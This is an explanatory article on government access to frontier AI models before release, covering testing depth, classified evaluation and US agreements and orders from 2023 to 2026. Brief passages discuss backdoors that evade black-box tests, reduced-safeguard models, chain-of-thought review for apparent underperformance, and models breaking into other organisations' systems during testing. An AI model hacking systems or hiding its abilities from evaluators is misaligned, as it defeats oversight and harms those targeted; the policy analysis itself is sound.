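# Government access to frontier AI models before release, including classified testing

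## What early government access to AI models is

Government access to AI models before release means that a company lets government officials examine or use a new model before the public can. Governments have sought such access since 2023. It concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Because a single model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and draft letters, officials cannot infer its dangers from its intended purpose, and someone has to test it.

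Pre-deployment access is access to a model that a developer gives a government before releasing the model to the public. "Deployment" is the engineering term for putting a model into service. After release, customers usually reach the model over the internet while it stays on the company's own computers, so the company can still change or withdraw it. Some developers instead publish the model's weights, which are the numbers, set during training, that make up the model. Anyone can then copy and run the model, and the developer cannot recall it.

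A model's release may not be a single event, because a company may give the model to chosen customers first. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump's Executive Order 14409, provides for an early-access period of up to 30 days that ends when the developer plans to give the model to such "trusted partners", which may be some time before everyone else gets it.

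### Three purposes

A state may want early access to an AI model in order to test it, use it, or control its release. Testing measures the model's dangers. In May 2026, the testing center in the US Commerce Department signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before public release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Using a model means putting it to government work. In June 2026, President Trump directed national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Controlling release means deciding whether, or to whom, a developer may offer a model. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the administration required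 Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

These purposes have different requirements. A tester needs the model for a few weeks and a company willing to listen to the findings. A government user needs a running service, normally under contract, for as long as the work lasts. Control requires legal power or other leverage over the company. An agency can therefore have what it needs for one purpose but not the others. For example, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) describes both the American and the British testing bodies as lacking regulatory powers.

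But the same model, and often the same finding, can serve all three. If an evaluation shows that a new model can break into well-defended computer networks, a safety official will see a reason for stronger safeguards, an intelligence officer may see a tool worth having, and a minister may want to stop the release. The dispute over early access is largely about whether a government that tests models for safety will go on to use them, including for military purposes, and to decide who else may have them.

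### How deep access goes

What a tester can learn depends on how much access to the model the developer gives. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the options in detail. It covers outside evaluators of every kind, private and public, and a government agency faces the same choices.

The shallowest form of early access is black-box access, in which the tester types requests and reads the replies, as customers do after release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes it as typical of most current third-party evaluations. It is enough to find glaring dangers and some jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. But if the model will not describe how to culture a pathogen, the tester cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or its safety training blocked the answer. Testers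 can also try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so a reassuring result depends on how skilfully they asked. Charnock and colleagues add that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular input triggers. Developers can grant this access fairly easily because the model never leaves their computers. The main burdens are staff time and perhaps a later launch.

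A reduced-safeguard version of a model refuses fewer of a tester's requests. Developers commonly train a model to refuse harmful requests and run separate filters, called classifiers, over its inputs and outputs. They can give a tester a copy that never had the refusal training (a "helpful-only" model), switch off the filters, or do both. The tester can then better estimate the most the model could do for someone who had defeated the safeguards and, by comparing it with the ordinary version, how much the safeguards hold back. Developers "frequently" give the US center such versions, according to NIST. These versions would also be especially useful to criminals. Charnock and colleagues mention that a malicious evaluator could use one to help with a cyberattack, and that testers who learn how to bypass a company's filters hold knowledge that would help attackers if it leaked.

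Deeper access includes the model's reasoning and the developer's own documents. Many models produce a chain of thought, the intermediate steps written out before the final answer, which customers may not see in full. A tester who can read it can more easily tell a real limit of ability from a refusal or apparent underperformance, and may catch dangerous reasoning behind a harmless-looking reply. The documents cover what went into the training data, how the company will set the model up for customers, what its own tests found and what safeguards it has built. The amount a company shares can vary widely. At the low end, OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, an assurance that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. At the high end, a developer hands over full test reports and transcripts, which could reveal, for example, that the company had reported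 results only with the safeguards switched on. The developer mostly risks exposing trade secrets and security details. Rivals could copy its methods for selecting data, and attackers could exploit the exact settings of its filters. An evaluator who works with several companies may also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

The deepest access is to the model's weights and the internal workings they produce. Short of that, the developer may let a tester see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each next word. The tester can then estimate how often a dangerous answer would appear without asking the same question thousands of times. Or the developer may allow fine-tuning, which is extra training on the tester's own data and can draw out abilities that ordinary prompting misses. With full, "white-box" access, the tester can inspect and alter the model's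 internal states while it runs. Charnock and colleagues judge that this gives the most accurate assessments, because it allows methods that can find dangerous capabilities or misaligned behaviour that questioning misses.

Access to the weights also carries the greatest risk for the developer, since anyone who copies them has the model. Even intermediate levels of access can reveal sensitive information. Researchers have worked out details of a model's size and architecture from log-probabilities alone. A developer can reduce the risk by having testers work on its premises or through an interface that keeps the weights on its servers. Charnock and colleagues think such measures, together with non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts and activity logs, can probably contain the risks. They rely largely on practice in other industries, and I would trust that analogy less when the asset is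 a single file that a foreign intelligence service might want to steal.

How much testers can do also depends on how long they have access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the British institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In a few days, testers can run existing tests but can seldom design new ones, so deep access may be largely wasted if it is brief. Over a longer period, the developer may keep changing the model, so the version tested may differ from the one the public gets.

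### What classification means

Some government testing takes place under the rules for state secrets. In the United States, the basic rules come from *Classified National Security Information*, an executive order that President Obama signed in 2009. It sets three levels of classification, based on the harm officials could reasonably expect from disclosure: "damage" to national security for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. To see classified information, a person needs an official finding of eligibility (a security clearance), a signed non-disclosure agreement and a "need to know" the particular information, so an engineer with a Top Secret clearance who has no part in a given test has no right to see its questions.

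The most sensitive intelligence work happens in rooms called sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). Staff leave phones, smart watches and memory sticks outside, and visitors without clearance stay under constant watch. Computers that handle secrets must also keep out unauthorised people, so officials cannot type a secret question into a model on a company's ordinary servers. The model has to run on a system approved for secrets, which may mean moving a copy of it there. The developer must then trust the government with its model, and most of the developer's staff cannot watch what the testers do with it.

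The reason for keeping test questions secret is clearest for nuclear weapons. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and on the production of the uranium and plutonium they need, unless the government has declassified it. To judge whether a model's advice on a weapon is correct, an examiner must know the correct answer, which may be secret. A well-chosen question can also be revealing, because it points to the step that a would-be bomb-maker finds hardest.

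In cybersecurity, the secret is often a weakness that still exists. The 2009 order allows officials to classify vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure that bear on national security, as well as cryptology, the making and breaking of codes. A realistic test of whether a model could penetrate a military network would amount to a description of how to do it. The case for secrecy is more mixed in biology. Officials may classify information about weapons of mass destruction, but the order bars them from classifying basic scientific research that has no clear link to national security, and much of the relevant science is in open journals. They may still classify a collection of individually harmless facts if the facts together reveal something that none of them reveals alone. That provision fits AI models rather well, since much of the worry about them is that they can assemble scattered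 public knowledge.

Under the 2009 order, officials may classify only information that the government owns, produced, commissioned or controls. The government's test questions and results can therefore be classified, but a company's model cannot be classified under the order merely because it is dangerous. Officials also may not classify information to hide errors, spare an agency embarrassment or restrain competition.

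Classified testing of frontier models dates back to at least April 2024, when US nuclear officials began trying to get dangerous information out of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic reports that after a year of this work, it began developing safeguards with the officials.

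### The government bodies

The US center is a small testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute after the president's 2023 executive order on AI. Under that name it made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which NIST announced in August 2024 in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept it within NIST. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* presented the change as a continuation of the center's core mission. On September 29, 2026, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) announced an order replacing the term "artificial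 intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government, and the center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page gives its official remit as leading "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, though its 2026 agreements with developers also provide for testing in classified environments.

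UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Transformer reported in July 2026 that the institute had more than three times as many staff as the US center. The two bodies have agreed to share research and model testing, and the British institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the country's authority on computer security.

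The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications for the United States and protects the government's most sensitive networks. In October 2024, President Biden ordered the NSA's AI Security Center to develop the ability to run rapid classified tests of AI models within 120 days, according to a summary of his memorandum by the law firm DLA Piper (2024). Since June 2026, the NSA's director has been responsible for deciding which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to be "covered frontier models", which are subject to the 30-day access period. The NSA also breaks into foreign systems, so testing models and using them are more closely linked there than anywhere else in the government.

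The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, looks after the American nuclear arsenal and has the secret knowledge needed to check a model's answers about weapons. Its staff carried out the tests on Claude. In his 2024 memorandum, Biden assigned the Energy Department and the NNSA to test for nuclear and radiological risks, using both classified and unclassified facilities, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank. The AI Safety Institute took on the unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported.

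The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director advises the president on cybersecurity policy. The NSA's director must consult the office's head, Sean Cairncross, when deciding which models are covered. Cairncross may also become more directly involved in testing. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that Lutnick invited him and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to co-manage the US center around April 2026.

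## The 2024 agreements and the October 2024 memorandum

American pre-deployment access grew out of voluntary commitments that the Biden administration secured in July 2023 from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test their systems internally and externally before release and to share information with governments, according to the American National Standards Institute's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023). The testing would cover biological and cyber threats, among other subjects, and would include red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and look for ways to make a system do harm. But the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limited the promises about particular models to those more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any other model then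 released. Eight more companies joined that September, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments a "bridge to government action".

The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* mentions only "independent experts" as outside testers, so the companies had not promised testing by the government. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, pointed out that the companies had not explained how red-team results would affect the decision to release a model. They also had not said whether outsiders would test the version about to be released or an earlier one.

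### Compulsory reporting, 2023 to 2025

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which added a legal duty to report. The order, published in the Federal Register (2023), directed the commerce secretary to require information from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term roughly means a large general-purpose model that could seriously endanger security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A model counts even if the version sold to customers has safeguards.

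Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights, and how they protected both the training and the weights from attack. They also had to report red-team results. Until NIST issued guidance on red-teaming, these included any results on whether a model could make biological weapons easier to obtain, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself.

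The order set a provisional reporting threshold of 10^26 computing operations used in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report. A cluster of that size, running at full capacity, would take just under 12 days to train a model at the general threshold. In September 2024, the Commerce Department estimated in the Federal Register (2024) that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that the model threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use".

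The department had sent a mandatory survey to developers on January 26, 2024. Its September proposal would have required companies to notify the department each quarter of any training run above the threshold that they planned for the next six months, then answer detailed questions within 30 days. The government could therefore have known about a model before its training began, much earlier than any pre-deployment test. But it would have had only the company's account of the model, without access to the model itself.

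The legal basis for the reporting rules was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents prepare American industry to support national defence. Section 705 allows the government to demand information for studies of industry's capacity to provide that support. The department therefore argued largely from military need. It said defence manufacturers would have to build these models into their products, so officials needed to know how many companies were making the models and how reliable and well protected the models were. Even the demand for safety test results rested partly on this argument. The rules therefore supported the use of AI as well as checks on its safety.

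The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, argued that Biden had exceeded his powers, because earlier presidents had used the act for tangible supply and production crises. I think the text of section 705 favours the department, because it expressly covers gathering information for industry studies. An order to delay a model's release would have been far harder to justify on that basis. The Institute for Law & AI read the public comments on the proposal and thought a court challenge was unlikely, but warned that the next administration could scrap the proposal. On January 20, 2025, as the Congressional Research Service records, President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, and with it the instruction that the proposal was meant to carry out.

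### The agreements of August 2024

The AI Safety Institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on August 29, 2024, gave it access to the companies' models, which the reporting rules had not done. According to NIST, each memorandum of understanding set out a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" from the company before and after their public release. The agreements also provided for joint research on measuring models' capabilities and risks, and on reducing those risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

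Access after release matters for testing because a company can change a model while customers are using it, and users may find abilities or jailbreaks that the first testers missed. Continued access lets officials check a fix or repeat an earlier test.

NIST did not publish the agreements. A spokesperson cited "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*. In its announcement, NIST did not specify a minimum testing period or a deadline for companies to provide a model. It did not define a "major" model or say whether testers would get versions with reduced safeguards, the model's reasoning, or only the access that customers have. It also did not claim a right to delay a release or promise to publish findings.

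The unpublished texts may include some of these terms, but a memorandum of understanding usually records what two parties intend to do, without a contract's penalties. A company that stopped cooperating would probably have risked its reputation and its relations with the government, but not a fine.

The companies had their own reasons to sign. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the agreement and wrote that it was important for such testing to happen "at a national level". Developers presumably prefer a single federal tester that cannot block a release over a different set of rules in every state.

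### Who was to test what

On October 24, 2024, two months after the agreements, Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25; Biden, 2024), which assigned the testing of frontier models to particular agencies and set deadlines. Section 3.3 made the AI Safety Institute the government's main point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing before and after release. If any agency concluded that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute would tell the developer and pass on recommendations, but the memorandum gave it no power to enforce them.

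The institute's first task was to "pursue" preliminary testing of at least two frontier models before their release. It had 180 days, until April 22, 2025, and the task was subject to the companies' cooperation. Biden named four abilities to look for:

- helping with offensive cyber operations
- speeding up the development of biological or chemical weapons
- carrying out malicious behaviour autonomously
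- automating the development and deployment of other models with these abilities

The institute was to share the risks it found, and suitable remedies, with the developer, the president's national security adviser and, where appropriate, other agencies. It was to do so before the model's release, so that the developer could still act on the findings.

The memorandum divided the testing by subject and by secrecy, and set deadlines for most of the classified work.

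| Risk | Unclassified tests | Classified tests | Deadline for classified work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber | AI Safety Institute | NSA's AI Security Center | Testing ability by February 21, 2025 |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department, mainly through the NNSA | Energy Department, mainly through the NNSA | Testing ability by February 21, 2025; first evaluations by April 22 |
| Chemical and biological | AI Safety Institute | Energy Department to start a pilot project | Joint plan by May 22, 2025; pilot by July 21 |
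| Autonomy | AI Safety Institute | No agency named | None |

The nuclear provisions are the most detailed, and they called for much deeper access than NIST had announced in August. The Energy Department had to develop automated evaluations, an interface for human experts to question a model, and facilities that could run tests with restricted nuclear data. It also had to work out the technical and legal means of moving companies' proprietary models into those facilities quickly and securely. Once the NNSA had a model at the right level of classification, the department had 30 days to complete an initial evaluation. It was to test the model largely as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning or other changes that might make it more capable.

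Biden also asked the department to recommend any corrective action warranted by its findings, including steps to prevent the disclosure of restricted data under the Atomic Energy Act. This is the closest section 3.3 comes to control over release. The rules on restricted data are binding even though the testing was voluntary, so a model that could produce such data might have created a legal problem for its developer.

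Classified work on chemical and biological risks was less advanced. The Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute first had to write a plan for it. They had to consider how to keep others from mistaking the evaluations for offensive weapons development, since a secret government project to test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen may look a lot like weapons research to outsiders.

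Any agency that tested an AI system, or paid for a test, had 30 days to send the institute its results, subject to secrecy rules. The institute had to report to the president by July 21, 2025, and at least once a year after that. In each report, it had to summarise the findings, state whether it had thought remedies necessary and how well they had worked, and judge whether the testing methods were good enough. The Energy Department had to submit a similar annual report on nuclear risks. Biden did not require either body to publish its report.

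### Testing and adoption in one memorandum

Biden also used the memorandum to speed up the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. He warned that the United States risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" if it did not act with responsible speed. National security adviser Jake Sullivan presented the policy at the National Defense University as a strategy for both using the power of AI and managing its risks (Stars and Stripes, 2024).

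Section 4 of the memorandum addressed obstacles to adopting AI. The Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had 30 days to set up a working group on buying AI. By May 2025, the group was to recommend ways to speed up purchases while keeping checks on safety, and to make it easier for companies without experienced contracting teams to compete. The department and the office were also to keep in regular contact with AI companies and their investors. Agencies had to speed up the "responsible approval" of AI for national security systems, the government's intelligence and military networks.

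The companies most likely to give the government models for testing were also obvious candidates to sell it models. In the memorandum, Biden formally separated testing from purchasing decisions. He barred the AI Safety Institute from evaluating models for national security use and left that to the agencies considering such use. Those agencies could still run their own tests before a model's release when deciding whether to buy it.

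The separation applied to the institute's duties more than to its findings. The institute could pass results to other agencies, and the NSA also tested models. The public text of section 3.3 does not forbid an agency that learns of a model's offensive abilities from considering them for its own operations. Executive Order 14110 had been stricter on one point, because it required the Energy Department to develop its tools for evaluating nuclear, biological and other threats "solely for the purposes of guarding against these threats". The memorandum's testing provisions do not include that limit, although a classified annex may have contained other rules.

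Limits on use appeared in a companion document, which the administration issued the same day. In its fact sheet, the White House maintained that agencies had to use AI both effectively and "only in ways that align with democratic values". Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* describes the three categories of regulated use in the framework: prohibited uses, high-impact uses and uses that affect federal employees. Under the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), agencies could not use AI to:

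- profile, target or track people solely for exercising rights such as free speech
- infer someone's religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or political identity from biometric data alone
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status
- circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI without warning the reader
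- remove human beings from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons

It also banned most uses of AI to detect people's emotions, and uses that unlawfully suppressed speech or disadvantaged people because of characteristics such as race or sex. The bans on suppressing speech and on discrimination largely repeated existing law, because they covered only unlawful uses. The rules on nuclear weapons and immigration decisions were more specific.

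The framework allowed high-impact uses of AI, subject to conditions. These uses included real-time biometric tracking for military or police action, and labelling someone a suspected terrorist if that could affect their liberty. Agencies could also deploy malicious software in which AI rewrites code without human oversight, at the risk of unintended effects or physical damage. The framework thus covered offensive use of AI as well as defence against it. Before a high-impact use, an agency had to weigh the benefits against the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators and arrange human oversight. It also had to seek an independent evaluation where practicable. Agencies had 180 days to start following these practices.

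Agencies had several ways around the conditions. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a practice for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if following the practice would create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer had to report each waiver to the head of the department and the national security adviser within three days, but the public would get only an annual count. Autonomous weapons came under a separate Defense Department directive. The framework gave no one a right to sue, and a committee of the National Security Council could amend it without Congress, so the protection for a company that shared a model depended on the administration in office.

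### The TRAINS taskforce

On November 20, 2024, the AI Safety Institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which it chaired, to bring the testing agencies together. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, one of the ten, announced its membership in late December (PNNL, 2024).

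Members were to work together to develop new tests, assess risks and run red-teaming exercises. Collaboration was needed because the institute had the agreements with developers, but other agencies had much of the expertise on weapons and the secure places to use it. A chemist at a national laboratory, for example, could help write a test that the institute's staff could not have written alone.

A civilian measurement body also led the taskforce, whose members included military and intelligence agencies. Its subjects included "conventional military capabilities" as well as nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks. NIST said the taskforce's purpose was to manage risks, maintain American leadership and prevent adversaries from misusing American technology. NIST did not explain what members could do with information about an unreleased model after a test. TRAINS continued after the administration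 that created it left office, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies.

### What the agencies had done by January 2025

By the time Biden left office, the government had the two agreements with developers, the taskforce and some published guidance. *Intersections of AI Work at NIST* (Locascio, 2024), a presentation given by NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, five days after the memorandum, lists five products that the agency had delivered under Executive Order 14110. They included software for testing how AI systems respond to attacks and draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models. Before the end of 2024, the American and British institutes had jointly tested a model from each of the two companies, enough to meet the memorandum's target of two. Classified nuclear testing of Claude had begun before the memorandum.

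Most of the memorandum's testing programme was still only a plan when Biden left office. Every dated testing task fell due later, between February 21 and July 21, 2025. These tasks included the NSA's rapid classified tests, the Energy Department's 30-day evaluations, the biological and chemical pilot project and the first annual reports. The deadlines within Biden's term concerned the government's adoption of AI. They covered setting up the procurement working group, a group to coordinate AI use across national security agencies, and the chief AI officers and governance boards required by the framework.

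Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 but left NSM-25 in force until he replaced it in June 2026, so the agencies kept their testing duties. Biden had ordered them to report on their progress by July 21, 2025, but those reports, too, were to go to the president.

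## US agreements and orders since 2025

Under President Trump, the government kept testing AI models before release, but it changed the list of dangers it tested for and gave the NSA a much larger role from June 2026. The Commerce Department made the first changes in mid-2025.

### The new mandate of 2025

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute in June 2025 and gave it new duties. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the renamed institute would sign voluntary agreements with AI developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

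All three subjects had been on Biden's list in October 2024, but Lutnick did not mention that list's last two items, autonomous malicious behaviour and the automated development of other dangerous models. The words "such as" left Lutnick's list open, and NSM-25 still assigned tests of autonomy to the center for another year, so the center could have kept running them. But "demonstrable" suggests a lower priority for dangers that nobody has yet observed, which in mid-2025 included most scenarios of AI systems escaping human control. The distinction between observed and unobserved dangers has since weakened. By August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

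Lutnick also wanted the center to compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, track the adoption of foreign systems, and look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' products. It would also represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The center therefore both examines American companies' models for dangers and defends those companies' interests overseas, and these two jobs could conflict if it found a serious problem with a model.

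Lutnick presented the reform as a break with the past, complaining that national security had been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations." FedScoop saw a move away from the word "safety" but thought the center's main role was largely unchanged. That assessment has been fairly accurate for testing, since the center stayed in NIST, remained the companies' main contact in government and continued to chair the TRAINS taskforce.

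A month later, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) set the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". One of its headings, listed on the White House's *AI Action Plan* page, calls for the government to be "at the forefront" of evaluating national security risks in frontier models. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the center would work with the models' developers on these evaluations. The plan also asked the center to check Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points.

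The administration wanted NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. These were the most widely noticed deletions in the plan, but they did not affect frontier testing. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, points out that the framework had not specifically mentioned misinformation.

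Since the center was renamed, most of the model evaluations that NIST lists among its publications have covered Chinese models, including several from DeepSeek and Z.ai, which reflects the new interest in foreign systems. Testers can examine these models without an agreement because the developers publish the weights, but early access to American models depends on the companies that make them.

### The agreements of May 2026

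On May 5, 2026, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of companies with announced agreements to five. According to NIST, the center had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Lutnick's directions and the Action Plan. As before, the agreements provide for joint research and for testing before and after release.

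NIST was more specific about the depth of access than it had been in 2024. It said that developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced safeguards, but this does not mean that the agreements require them to. The agreements also support testing in classified environments. Lutnick's mandate has the center lead only unclassified evaluations, so another agency presumably leads classified ones.

Evaluators from across the government may take part in the tests, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS taskforce, whose founding members included the NSA and the Defense Department's digital and AI office. Military or intelligence staff may therefore examine the model of a company that signs with the Commerce Department. NIST said the work's purposes include voluntary product improvements and a clear understanding in government of "the state of international AI competition". Officials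 need that understanding for strategic planning, whether or not a given model is dangerous.

By the time of the announcement, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations. Biden's memorandum had asked for two in its first 180 days, so testing had become routine. The total is a weaker guide to quality, because an evaluation could mean a few days of running existing tests or weeks of work by specialists. NIST did not say how many of these came before a model's release, but it did say that some covered state-of-the-art models "that remain unreleased".

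The Congressional Research Service criticized the 2024 agreements because they did not provide for public transparency about testing or include every frontier developer. Fewer frontier developers are now left out, but Meta, for example, was not among the five companies.

### How 90 days became 30

While the center was signing these agreements, the White House was drafting an executive order on the most capable models. The immediate cause was Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find thousands of unknown weaknesses in widely used software faster than defenders could repair them. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that Anthropic delayed its release and gave a preview to about 150 organisations involved in cyber defence. The order later followed the same pattern of release, first to defenders and then to everyone.

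An early draft of the executive order gave the government 90 days with a new model. Trump planned to sign it on May 21, 2026, but abruptly rejected it after speaking to David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who had left in March to co-chair the president's council of science advisers. LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* takes this account from Politico, which also reported a three-way split within the administration. Sacks wanted to put innovation first. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on models such as Mythos because he feared foreign adversaries would turn them into weapons. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favoured a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government a first look.

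Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want anything "that's gonna get in the way of that lead". The order he signed on June 2 was almost identical to the draft, LaCasse notes, except that it allowed 30 days instead of 90. Sacks called the change a "game changer" because companies could now comply "without delaying new model releases". That is true of a company that already tests a finished model for a month before anyone outside receives it, but a faster company would have to delay the release or give the government less time.

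OpenAI's Sam Altman said the order "gets the balance right", and Anthropic called it an important step. The shorter period probably helped win their support, but it also reduced what testers could do. Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 working days, which barely meets the 20 working days in the European Union's code of practice.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Section 3 of the order gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to set up the new system. Trump put the Treasury, the NSA (acting for the Defense Department) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, acting for the Department of Homeland Security) in charge. They had to consult several others, including the Commerce Department through NIST's director. The section does not mention the US center, even though the center had the existing agreements with developers and had already tested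 dozens of models.

Clause (a) requires officials to develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tasks for measuring and comparing models' "advanced cyber capabilities", and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, others from the Defense Department. The wording suggests that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models exceed it.

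The threshold is based only on cyber capability, so a model that gave excellent advice on growing pathogens but was poor at hacking would fall below it. The center's agreements would be the main route to testing such a model. The threshold is classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and officials share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

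Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected that a company has no say in whether the NSA labels its model: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." Koopman is right about the text, since clause (a) does not require the developer's consent. But the order attaches no penalty or duty to the label, only an invitation to provide access. The NSA would also normally need the developer's help to test a model before release. The label would matter more if customers, insurers or other agencies treated it as a warning, or if the government used a different legal power against labeled models.

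Officials must design a voluntary framework with developers. Under its first part, clause (b)(i), a developer may ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition of a covered model. The threshold is secret, so a company may have no other reliable way to find out. An early answer also helps with planning, because a company that learns a week before launch that its model is covered can hardly offer a month of access without delaying the launch.

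Under clause (b)(ii), a developer may give the government access to a covered model "for a period of up to 30 days" before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The period ends at that planned release, although Breaking Defense, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026) and much other coverage describe it as the 30 days before public release. If a company plans to give a model to selected banks and power companies on September 1 and to the public on October 1, the government's 30 days could begin on August 2, which is 60 days before the public release.

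The order sets no minimum period, so a company could offer three days and still comply. It also does not specify how long trusted partners may have exclusive access to a model, or address companies that release directly to the public without a partner stage.

Access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Including "use" lets the parties agree, for example, that an agency may test a model but not employ it in operations. Trump left the content of any such limit to the framework, and under section 5 the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A company that wanted firm protection would therefore need a separate contract.

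Under clause (b)(iii), developers and the government are to "collaborate" in selecting the trusted partners that receive a covered model early. The stated aims are secure innovation and stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure. Section 2 separately directs CISA to help agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order therefore provides for using these models, at least for defence, as well as testing them.

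There is a good case for giving hospitals early access to a model so they can repair their software before criminals can use the model to attack it. But a place on the early-access list is also commercially valuable, and the government now helps decide who gets one. This gives the government some influence over a model's release, even if it never tries to stop the release.

Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Companies had feared that voluntary review would become compulsory approval. The clause prevents officials from using section 3 as the legal basis for compulsory approval, but it does not forbid the use of other laws, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers. Later the same month, the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market.

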